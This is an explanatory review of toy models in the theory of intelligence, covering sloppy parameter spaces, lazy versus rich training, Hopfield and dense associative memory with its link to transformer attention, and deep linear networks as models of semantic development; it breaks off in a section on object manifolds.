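# Mechanistic theories of intelligence in natural and artificial systems: what toy models explain and what stays open

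## What a toy model is and how it can explain learning

A mechanistic theory of intelligence tries to explain what a brain or an artificial neural network can do in terms of how its parts interact. The parts are nerve cells and the synapses between them in a brain, and simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers, called weights, in an artificial network. None of these parts is intelligent. A synapse passes a signal on more or less strongly, and a weight multiplies the number that one unit sends to the next. Yet networks of them recognise faces, recall names and write software. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have worked for decades on whether intelligence can be derived from simple parts in a similar way, and the question is still open.

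The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and large artificial networks have hundreds of billions of weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone who trains an artificial network can record every weight at every step. These networks are still hard to understand because they are so complex. Researchers therefore study toy models, which are deliberately simplified systems, small or regular enough that a person can calculate their behaviour or inspect all of it. Physicists have long used such systems too. The hydrogen atom is far simpler than most matter, but much of what physicists understand about larger atoms started with it.

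### Eight open problems and a reason for simplifying

The physicist Haiping Huang, of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, drew up a list of problems for this programme in 2023 and revised it the following year. Huang (2024), in *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, asks for a theory of:

1. representation learning: how a network turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into internal patterns from which the answer is easy to read off;
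2. generalisation: why a network with far more weights than training examples still gets new examples right;
3. adversarial robustness: why a change to an image that people hardly notice can make a network misclassify it;
4. continual learning: how a system can learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones;
5. causal learning: whether a network that fits correlations can work out the effect of an intervention;
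6. the brain's internal model: how neural activity, including activity without any stimulus, comes to reflect the outside world;
7. next-token prediction: what a language model acquires when its training consists of predicting the next word or piece of a word;
8. subjective experience: how there comes to be something it is like to be in a mental state.

Some of these problems are more ready for mathematics than others, since researchers can measure generalisation but have no agreed way to measure subjective experience. Huang considers a unified framework for all of neural computation very challenging and perhaps impossible, whereas Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory of at least how artificial networks learn.

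Toy models leave out almost everything, but Huang argues that most of what they omit has little influence on large-scale behaviour. On this view, brains and deep networks have many "sloppy" dimensions, along which details can vary with little visible effect, and few "stiff" ones, along which a small change alters the whole system.

The two words come from the study of models with many adjustable parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, illustrate them with a sum of decaying exponentials, such as a mixture of radioactive substances might produce:

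y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t) + …

An experimenter measures only the total y and wants to recover the separate decay rates θ. Suppose there are two rates, 1.0 and 1.2. At time 1 the total is 0.669. Raise both rates by 0.1 and it drops to 0.605. Raise the faster rate by 0.1 and lower the slower one by the same amount, and it hardly moves, to 0.679. The sum of the rates is a stiff combination here and their difference a sloppy one. For larger models the same comparison uses the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

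g_μν = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ_μ)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_ν),

where i runs over the measurements. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the sensitivity of the predictions to a move in each of several perpendicular directions in parameter space. In sloppy models each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so that together they span many orders of magnitude. Seventeen models from systems biology all show this pattern. Such a model can predict well even when most of its parameters are unknown, provided that the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data.

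There is evidence that something similar holds for deep networks. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked the predictions of networks with different architectures and training methods during training, and found that they all moved within a low-dimensional space. This held even for artificial inputs that varied about equally in all 200 of their directions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes linear models that can be solved on paper and attributes the effect to the low dimensionality of the task. If that is right, a small model of the task may capture much of how a large network learns it.

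Evidence from brains fits Huang's argument less well. *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter dimensions, respectively*, a study of the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, found that the cortex shifted between synchronised and desynchronised states along stiff dimensions, as expected, but that its responses to stimuli ran along sloppy ones. A model that kept only the stiff dimensions would describe the overall state of the cortex but miss its response to a sound. "Sloppy" therefore means unimportant for a particular observable, which anyone building a toy model has to specify.

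### Marr's three levels, and theories from above and below

What counts as an explanation also depends on the question. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes his example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes rules such as that the order of the items does not change the total. The algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation level is the wires and transistors, which could be replaced with cogs without changing the theory of addition.

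A top-down theory starts from the computation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from work led by the linguist R. Thomas McCoy. Training rewards a language model for predicting probable text. From this fact alone, McCoy's group reasoned that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. The group predicted this strange error without knowing anything about the network's insides, and for the same reason their theory cannot be used to identify which weights produce it.

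A bottom-up theory starts from the parts and derives the behaviour of the whole. For example, many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond best to an edge at one angle. A model can produce such cells with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together, without specifying what the cells are for. A top-down theory called sparse coding also produces them, but it assumes that the area's goal is to represent each image with as few active cells as possible. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* shows that the sparse coding algorithm is a special case of Hebbian learning with a nonlinear response, so the two approaches lead to the same equations.

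The two approaches do not always fit together this well, and each camp has criticized the other harshly. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, argued that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, approvingly quotes Marr's 1975 verdict that a neural network theory without close ties to real anatomy and some unexpected, testable prediction "is of no value". From the other side, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, called the entities of top-down probabilistic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", because nothing in the actual processes of thought corresponds to them.

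Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, later added learning, which Marr's scheme had left out. He put it above the computational level, arguing that an account of how a system learns may be deeper than an account of what it has learned. This revision supports the bottom-up approach, as most toy models of artificial networks explain how a system learns. Huang's favourite precedent, the Hopfield network, is a bottom-up account of memory.

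### The working parts

An artificial neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has several layers, each feeding the next. The pattern of activity in a layer is its representation of the input.

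Training adjusts the weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, for instance by the average squared difference. Gradient descent then changes all the weights θ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives how much the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the gradient.

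Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose distinctive component is attention. The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. An attention layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the output is

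Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If a token's match scores with two others are 2 and 0, it takes 88% of its new information from the first and 12% from the second. In a model that predicts text, a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. Layers of attention alternate with layers of ordinary neurons.

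In a teacher-student model, one network with fixed weights (the teacher) labels the examples, and a second (the student) learns from them. Because the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can measure how far the student's weights are from the teacher's as well as how often the student errs.

An order parameter is one of a few summary numbers that are enough to describe a system with very many parts. The standard example is the magnetisation of a piece of iron, the average alignment of its atoms. When teacher and student each consist of a single neuron, the angle between their weight vectors is an order parameter. For random inputs in many dimensions, it determines the student's error rate on new examples, regardless of the individual weights. Order parameters can change abruptly. A magnet heated past a critical temperature loses its magnetisation, which physicists call a phase transition.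 In learning, the quantity that is varied is often the number of examples, and Huang cites a simple network that goes abruptly from poor to perfect generalisation as this number grows.

These calculations describe what happens on average, for typical data and typical starting weights. Classical learning theory mostly proved worst-case bounds, which hold for any data but are often far too pessimistic. They suggested that a network with many more weights than examples should memorise its training data and fail on everything else, which is not what deep networks do. An average-case result can be much more precise, but it depends on an assumption about what typical data look like. It may not apply to photographs and sentences, which are not random vectors, or to inputs chosen by an adversary, which are not typical.

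### Lazy and rich learning

One small teacher-student model shows how these tools work together, and it settled a question about large networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, devised it, and Simon and colleagues repeated it in a slightly different form. The inputs have two dimensions, so that one can draw each neuron's weights as an arrow on a page. The teacher has three ReLU neurons. The student has n = 200 and computes

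f(x) = (α/n) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and α is a fixed number that multiplies the whole output.

With α = 0.1, the student's arrows grow much longer during training and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. The student has learned the features that generate the labels. With α = 30, the arrows stay almost where they started, although the loss also falls. Researchers call the first kind of training rich, or feature learning, and the second lazy.

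The reason is a matter of leverage. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights produces a large change in the output, so the student can fit the data before its weights have gone anywhere. Over such a short distance the network is almost exactly a straight-line function of its weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the starting weights and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the output starts at zero, then over a fixed training time the weights move a distance of order 1/α, while the gap between their path and that of the linear approximation shrinks faster, as 1/α². A lazy network is therefore doing linear regression on features that its random starting weights happened to provide. All that matters about those features is how similar they make any two inputs x and x′, and a fixed function called the neural tangent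 kernel gives this similarity: K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀).

In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues used 20 student neurons and 15 training examples, and varied the size of the starting weights instead of α. The two changes are interchangeable for this type of network because doubling all the weights quadruples the output. They also ran a version with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 student neurons and 1,000 examples. As the starting weights grew and training became lazier, the error on new examples rose until it levelled off at exactly the error of the linear approximation.

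This mattered because theorists had just proved that very wide networks, with the usual starting weights, become lazy as their width goes to infinity. Linear models are well understood, so deep learning would be too if real networks were lazy. The linear theory does account for some puzzles, such as how a network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise. But *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that infinite width does not have to produce laziness. Dividing the summed output of n neurons by √n makes a very wide network lazy, while dividing by n lets its features keep changing, and the network can then outperform the lazy one. Huang still listed which regime explains deep learning's success as an open question. Simon and colleagues favour the rich regime, where features keep changing, for networks in general, though they note evidence that the fine-tuning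 of language models, a short further round of training, is close to lazy.

### When a toy model explains something

A model can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) makes this point about models of living cells. In a sloppy model, most parameter combinations hardly affect the observable behaviour, so matching that behaviour is weak evidence that the model's mechanism operates in the cell. The next step has to be finding out what controls the behaviour, and even a control that works in the model may not work anywhere else. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, the philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish between knowing how a phenomenon could arise and knowing how it actually does. Toy models based on an established theory can provide the second kind of understanding, while those without one sometimes provide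 only the first. Most toy models of neural networks have little or no established theory behind them.

This suggests that a toy model explains a phenomenon if it reproduces the phenomenon, shows which quantity controls it, and makes a prediction that holds in a system that wasn't used to build the model. The last requirement, which is close to Marr's demand for unexpected, testable predictions, is the one toy models fail most often.

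In the model of lazy learning, a network can fit its data without learning features, and the scale of its output controls whether this happens. The model implies that multiplying a practical image network's output by a large number should make the network lazy, and probably less accurate. Chizat and colleagues tried this with VGG-11, a standard network for classifying images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the multiplier, α, from 1 to 10 million, accuracy fell and then levelled off, and the neurons ended up responding to almost the same inputs as before training. In a further comparison using widened networks, the ordinary VGG-11 classified 89.7% of new images correctly and its lazy counterpart 61.7%. For ResNet, a more modern design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

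Laziness itself may explain only part of that gap. The lazy networks reached 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy even on their own training images, because the linear problem they had to solve was numerically ill-behaved. Another group had reached 77.4% with a specially designed linearised network, and older methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, but none of these methods matched the ordinary networks.

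The model does not explain why the rich student's arrows turn towards the teacher at all, or why large networks find useful features among so many useless ones. Chizat and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this was still not understood theoretically. By 2026, Simon and colleagues could cite a range of solvable models of feature learning, each covering one part of the problem, but no framework that joins them.

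## Associative memory in the Hopfield network

Associative memory is the recall of a whole item from part of it. In *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, Huang holds up a model of this ability, the Hopfield network, as the precedent. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good associative memory should produce the complete reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)". Hopfield, a physicist, asked whether this ability could arise from the interactions of many simple neurons, much as magnetism arises from the interactions of atoms.

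Hopfield's model can be written in a few lines of algebra. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) recounts that the model led to the Boltzmann machine and deep-belief networks, both forerunners of modern deep learning, and that Hopfield and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work.

### Storing and recalling a pattern

Each of the N neurons is either firing (s_i = +1) or silent (s_i = −1). Hopfield mostly wrote 1 and 0, but he noted that +1 and −1 double the storage at a given accuracy. A memory is a pattern ξ of N such values. To store P patterns, one sets the weight between neurons i and j to

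J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with J_ii = 0,

where μ runs over the patterns. This is a Hebbian rule: every pattern in which the two neurons agree adds 1/N to the weight between them, and every pattern in which they disagree subtracts 1/N.

For recall, one sets the neurons to the damaged pattern and then updates them one at a time, in random order:

s_i ← sign(h_i), where h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j.

Eight neurons are enough to see this work. Store two patterns,

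A = (+ + + + − − − −)
B = (+ − + − + − + −),

and start the network in A with its first neuron flipped to −. The other seven neurons all match A, which adds 7/8 to the first neuron's input. Pattern B contributes −1/8. The total is +0.75, so the neuron flips back to +. The inputs to the other seven neurons already have the right signs, and the network stays in A from then on.

Hopfield proved that the network must always settle somewhere. He defined an energy,

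E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij s_i s_j,

which changes by ΔE = −Δs_i h_i when neuron i changes by Δs_i. A neuron changes only when its sign differs from that of h_i, and it then takes the sign of h_i. So Δs_i and h_i have the same sign, and the energy falls. In the example it drops from −1.5 to −3. Because the network has a finite number of states, it eventually reaches one from which no single flip lowers the energy. Such a state is an attractor. One can picture a landscape with a valley at each stored pattern, in which the damaged pattern is a point somewhere on the slope.

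The proof requires symmetric weights, J_ij = J_ji, because flipping a neuron changes the energy through both its incoming and outgoing weights, while h_i contains only the incoming ones. Real synapses are not symmetric, so Hopfield ran simulations in which each pair of neurons was connected in only one direction. Recall became less accurate, but the network still had stable states. He also replaced every weight with its sign, and 100 neurons then stored nine patterns about as accurately as they had stored twelve before. Huang's case for toy models relies on this insensitivity to detail.

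With 30 neurons and five stored patterns, Hopfield's network settled into the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when the starting state differed from it in at most five neurons, but only about 20% of the time when it differed in twelve. From random starting states, about 10% of runs ended in stable states that resembled none of the stored patterns.

### How many patterns fit

A short calculation gives a first estimate of the capacity. Suppose that the patterns are random and the network starts exactly in pattern 1. Multiply the input to neuron i by the value the neuron ought to have:

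ξ_i^1 h_i ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠1} Σ_{j≠i} ξ_i^1 ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j^1.

The 1 is the signal from the stored pattern, and the double sum is noise from all the others. The sum has about PN terms, each +1 or −1 at random, so its variance is about PN. Dividing the sum by N gives a variance of P/N. The neuron is wrong if the noise is below −1, which is √(N/P) standard deviations from its mean. With N = 1,000 and P = 100, that is 3.16 standard deviations, so about 0.08% of neurons, or less than one on average, are wrong after the first step.

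With 200 patterns, the same formula gives an error rate of only 1.3% after the first step, but recall fails completely at that load. Each wrong neuron adds noise to the inputs of all the others, which can make more of them wrong in later steps.

To follow this process to its end, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, borrowed methods from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Their main order parameter is the overlap

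m = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i s_i,

which is 1 for perfect recall and close to 0 for an unrelated state. For very large networks they found that a state close to each stored pattern exists up to P ≈ 0.138N. At the limit m is still 0.967, and only about 1.5% of neurons are wrong. Just beyond it these states vanish and m jumps to zero, which is a phase transition. This happens to all the patterns at once, and the network ends up in states that have no substantial overlap with any of them. In simulations of finite networks, which Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) describe in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation*, some overlap survived above the limit, but with too many errors to be of use.

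The result also settled a disagreement about capacity. Hopfield had estimated about 0.15N patterns from simulations of 30 and 100 neurons, while other theorists had derived N/(2 ln N), which is only 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. The smaller figure is the limit for recall without a single wrong neuron.

Neither number applies directly to a brain. Both assume random patterns in which half the neurons fire, whereas in the cortex only a small fraction fire at a time. For patterns with a fraction f of active neurons and a suitably adjusted Hebbian rule, *Models of delay activity* (Seung, 2002) gives a capacity of about N/(2f|ln f|). If 1% of neurons are active, that is roughly 11N patterns, although each carries less information. Similar memories, by contrast, are harder to store separately. When Hopfield stored two patterns that differed in only ten of 100 neurons, they often merged into one.

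### Picture sequences in the monkey's temporal cortex

The best-known comparison with a brain uses recordings that the neuroscientist Yasushi Miyashita published in 1988. As Seung describes the experiment, a monkey saw one of 97 computer-generated colour patterns for 0.2 seconds, waited 16 seconds, and then had to compare a second picture with the first. During training, the first pictures always came in the same order. Neurons in the anterior ventral temporal cortex kept firing through the delay, each for only a few of the pictures, as one would expect of a network in an attractor. But pictures that had been neighbours in the training sequence evoked similar activity even though they did not look alike. Hopfield's model does not explain this, because its attractors for unrelated patterns are unrelated.

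Griniasty, Tsodyks and Amit (1993), in *Conversion of Temporal Correlations Between Stimuli to Spatial Correlations Between Attractors*, repaired the model with a small change. They let learning associate each pattern with its neighbours in the sequence as well as with itself:

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ (ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ + a ξ_i^(μ+1) ξ_j^μ + a ξ_i^(μ−1) ξ_j^μ).

If the network starts in pattern μ, neuron i now receives ξ_i^μ + aξ_i^(μ+1) + aξ_i^(μ−1). As long as a is below ½, this input has the same sign as ξ_i^μ, and the neuron keeps its state. Above ½, the sign is reversed wherever both neighbouring patterns differ from pattern μ, which happens in a quarter of the neurons. These neurons flip, the state moves towards the neighbouring patterns, and the patterns next to those begin to influence it too. Uezu, Hirano and Okada, in *Retrieval Properties of Hopfield and Correlated Attractors in an Associative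 Memory Model*, give the final overlaps for a cycle of 13 patterns: 0.60 with the pattern shown, 0.40 with each of its neighbours, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 with the next three on each side, and zero with the rest. As a result, the attractors for two pictures are correlated if the pictures are up to five places apart. Griniasty and colleagues reported the same distance in Miyashita's data, and in their model it stays at five over a range of values of a.

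The match is impressive, but it depends on which patterns learning connects. *Associative memory model with arbitrary Hebbian length* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), from Huang's group, also connects each pattern to the one two places away, and the distance grows from 5 to 15. A very different rule fits the recordings too. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) subtracts each pattern's association with itself, where Hopfield adds it, and strengthens the associations between neighbours. Its best version reproduces Miyashita's correlations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). The recordings therefore support the idea that learning stores the order of events in the synapses, but they do not show which rule it uses. They were also known before anyone built these models, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

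One of Miyashita's findings counts against attractors as a general account of short-term memory. When the monkeys saw 97 new pictures, activity during the delay was weak, yet they remembered the new pictures as well as the old ones. A strong attractor formed over months of training was therefore probably not what kept a new picture in mind for 16 seconds. Attractors also have difficulty explaining recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory, where the pattern of activity partly changes and partly stays stable while an animal holds something in mind. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* compared these recordings with several trained networks. The network that behaved like a classical attractor memory was a poor match because its activity was already close to its final state when the cue disappeared.

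Attractors of some kind seem to exist in nervous tissue. In *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*, Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues (2011) called the direct evidence from higher cortical areas sparse, but better recording methods have since added to it. In *Revealing and reshaping attractor dynamics in large networks of cortical neurons*, Beer and Barak (2024) found a set of recurring activity patterns in cultured cortical cells and showed that they act as separate attractors. When they repeatedly evoked one pattern by electrical stimulation, it disappeared from the culture's spontaneous activity, although stimulation could still produce it. Beer and Barak explain this by a Hebbian-like strengthening of connections. In Hopfield's network, however, strengthening a pattern deepens its valley, which should make the network fall into it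 more often.

### Dense associative memory

For use in a machine, 0.138N is a severe limit. A photograph of 1,000 pixels would need a neuron for each pixel, and the network could then hold fewer than 140 photographs. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, trace the problem to the shape of the energy. Apart from constants, Hopfield's energy is minus the sum of the squared matches between the current state and each stored pattern. They replaced the square with a higher power:

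E = −Σ_μ (ξ^μ · s)^n.

With 1,000 neurons, the match ξ^μ · s is 1,000 for the right pattern and typically about 32 for an unrelated one. Squaring makes the right pattern's contribution about 1,000 times as large as an unrelated one's, and cubing makes it about 32,000 times as large. Higher powers thus reduce the relative noise from the other patterns, and capacity grows in proportion to N^(n−1). By Krotov and Hopfield's formula, 1,000 neurons with n = 3 can hold about 33,000 patterns at the 0.08% error rate that the original network has with 100 patterns.

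The extra capacity requires more storage, because computing the update requires the patterns themselves. In this case they are 33 million numbers, while the original network has about half a million separate weights. The energy for n = 3 also multiplies the activities of neurons in threes, while a synapse connects two. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) summarises Krotov and Hopfield's later solution, in which a second layer of neurons, joined to the first by ordinary pairwise connections, has the same effect.

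Krotov and Hopfield also showed that a single update of a dense memory is equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer. For a version of the energy that ignores negative matches, n = 2 corresponds to ordinary ReLU neurons. They trained such networks on handwritten digits, using gradient descent to learn the 2,000 memories. The memories became features shared by many digits when n was small and blurred prototypes of whole digits when n was large. Networks with n = 3 made slightly fewer errors than those with n = 2.

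### Attention as one step of recall

An exponential function is sharper than any power, and with it the capacity for binary patterns rises to 2^(N/2). Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, adapted this version to patterns of continuous numbers. For stored patterns x_i and a current state q, their energy is

E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · q) + ½ q · q + constant,

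where β controls how sharply the network distinguishes between good and poor matches. The slope of this energy is zero where q equals a certain weighted average of the stored patterns, and the update moves the state to that average:

q_new = Σ_i p_i x_i, with p = softmax(β x_1 · q, β x_2 · q, …).

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the energy converges to a stationary level under repeated updates, and that one update gets very close to the right pattern if the patterns are well separated. For two patterns with match scores of 2 and 0, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the first pattern's share of the new state from 88% to more than 99.99%.

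This is also the formula for attention in a transformer, where the state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and β is 1/√d. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) explains that the match is exact only if the layer has a single attention head (most have several) and the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values leave their inputs unchanged. In a working transformer these matrices differ, so a head compares the query with one set of vectors and returns a mixture of another. Its output need not resemble the query, whereas Hopfield's network returns a repaired version of its input.

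The identity shows that attention is a lookup by content and that a single step can be enough. It also suggests sorting the heads of a trained model by whether they pick out one token, average over a group, or average over everything. Ramsauer and colleagues concluded that heads in the first layers mostly average over everything and those in higher layers mostly average over groups. So by their account, these heads do not typically recall a single stored pattern, which was the purpose of Hopfield's model. They also built the update into other networks as a memory layer, and it improved on the best earlier results in three of four tests that required labelling whole sets of items.

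The analogy leaves out most of what one would want to explain about a language model. The "stored patterns" are the tokens of the text that the model is currently processing, so they change with every prompt. The identity does not cover the facts that the model learned in training, which are in its weights. The proof of convergence concerns repeated steps in one energy landscape, but a transformer takes one step and passes the result to a layer with different matrices. The capacity theorem assumes random patterns, but the vectors for words in a sentence are not random.

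Ganguli (2026) is more careful than the title of Ramsauer and colleagues' paper, calling the transformer "closely related to a modified Hopfield network". Other recent work develops the memory models themselves. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) combines them with a continuous form of attention to save memory, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews how they are used to model cell differentiation and the self-assembly of molecules. To find out whether a trained language model works like an associative memory, researchers would have to measure its heads. For instance, they could repeat a head's update with the same keys and check whether the result settles on something the rest of the model can use.

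Even a positive result would not explain why the matrices produce useful matches. Hopfield assumed that his network would receive suitably coded inputs, and wrote that in vision an earlier stage should already have extracted the features. A transformer, however, has to learn that coding from its data.

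## Representation learning in deep linear networks

A linear network is the simplest model in which one can follow how a network learns to encode its inputs. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved this model in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). A hidden layer turns the input x into a representation h = W₁x, and an output layer turns h into an answer ŷ = W₂h.

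The second layer changes how the network learns but not what it can compute, since the single matrix W₂W₁ would give the same outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the two matrices separately, and the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other. The learning equations are therefore nonlinear even though the network is linear.

### The growth of a single mode

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, learning depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

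Suppose that the initial weights are small and that each mode has its own path through the hidden layer, with weight a in the first layer and b in the second. The network's current strength for that mode is u = ab, and its error is s − ab. Gradient descent in very small steps then gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale. It follows that a² − b² never changes, so a path that starts balanced, with a = b, stays balanced. By the product rule,

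τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u is there because a path that is weak in both layers passes on little of the signal, and little of the correction. Growth is therefore slow at first, then fast, and slow again as u approaches s:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. This is the S-shaped curve that also describes a population growing towards a limit.

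With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches 90% of its final value at t = 1.70, when a mode with s = 1 is still at 3%. The weaker mode reaches 90% at t = 4.55. Learning time is thus roughly proportional to 1/s. The ratio here is 2.7 instead of 3 because learning time also depends on the logarithm of s/u₀. The stronger mode is learned first because the network is deep. In a single-layer network, u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so both modes reach 90% at t = 2.30.

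Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself. The two modes take 0.73 and 2.20 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of their final values, whatever the value of u₀. With tiny initial weights, the loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. If a path instead starts with a large weight in either layer, training is again in the lazy regime. There, a² + b² hardly changes, the mode approaches its final value at a rate that does not depend on s, and the loss no longer falls in steps.

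### Why animals and plants come apart before canaries and salmon

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied this solution to how children acquire concepts. They also confirmed in simulations that it describes networks that start from small random weights. In their model, the input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network has to produce the item's properties.

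A small version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow. The two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. If we write 1 for each property an item has and 0 for each it lacks, we get a table with four modes.

| Mode | Singular value |
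|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 1 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because all four items and more of the properties contribute to it, so the network learns it first. To show that this holds beyond one table, Saxe and colleagues generated data from an evolutionary tree, in which each property passes down the branches with a small chance of changing on each branch. Broad distinctions had larger singular values than fine ones. A deep linear network trained on such data must therefore separate animals from plants before it separates robins from canaries, whereas a single-layer network learns both distinctions at almost the same time.

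The solution also explains temporary false predictions. When the input is the salmon, the mode that all items share contributes 0.25 to the output for "flies", because one item in four flies. The distinction between animals and plants adds another 0.25, because one animal in two flies. The distinction between canary and salmon contributes −0.5, which brings the total to zero. If the stages are well separated, the output stays near 0.5 for a while before the network learns this last distinction, although no training example shows a salmon that flies. This never happens in a single-layer network.

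Studies of children broadly fit this picture. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and their development can stand still for a long time and then change abruptly. Some children believe that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience. Young children also extend a new fact about one living thing to its distant relatives, while older children extend it only to close ones. The network's generalizations narrow in the same way during training, because the hidden representations of different items start out similar and move apart.

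These matches are all qualitative, and one finding points the other way. People name things fastest at an intermediate level, as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that infants make distinctions before they can name things, and that common words have an advantage. But in experiments with artificial categories, where researchers control how often each item appears, people still often learn the intermediate level first. The model always learns the broadest level first when the data are purely tree-like, but it learns the intermediate level first if categories at that level are strongly unlike one another. Because the model can produce either order, a strict test would require measuring what children see and hear.

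A further result concerns whether the network learns a category at all. Suppose that K_o of N_o items tend to share K_f of N_f properties, and that everything else is noise. Learning depends on a single number,

C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f), with SNR = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)),

where p is the chance that an item in the category has one of its properties and q is the background chance. The network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C = 1.26. The network can pick it out although nobody has told it which items belong together or which properties matter.

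### How deep networks untangle objects

In this model each item has its own input, so the network never has to recognise a canary. Recognising one in photographs is harder because the same bird produces very different pixels when it moves, turns or flies into shadow. The patterns of activity that these images evoke in a layer form an object manifold. A later neuron that computes a weighted sum can distinguish canaries from salmon only if a flat surface, called a hyperplane, separates the two manifolds. According to a common account, the manifolds are tangled in the pixels and early layers, and successive layers untangle them until a hyperplane can separate them.

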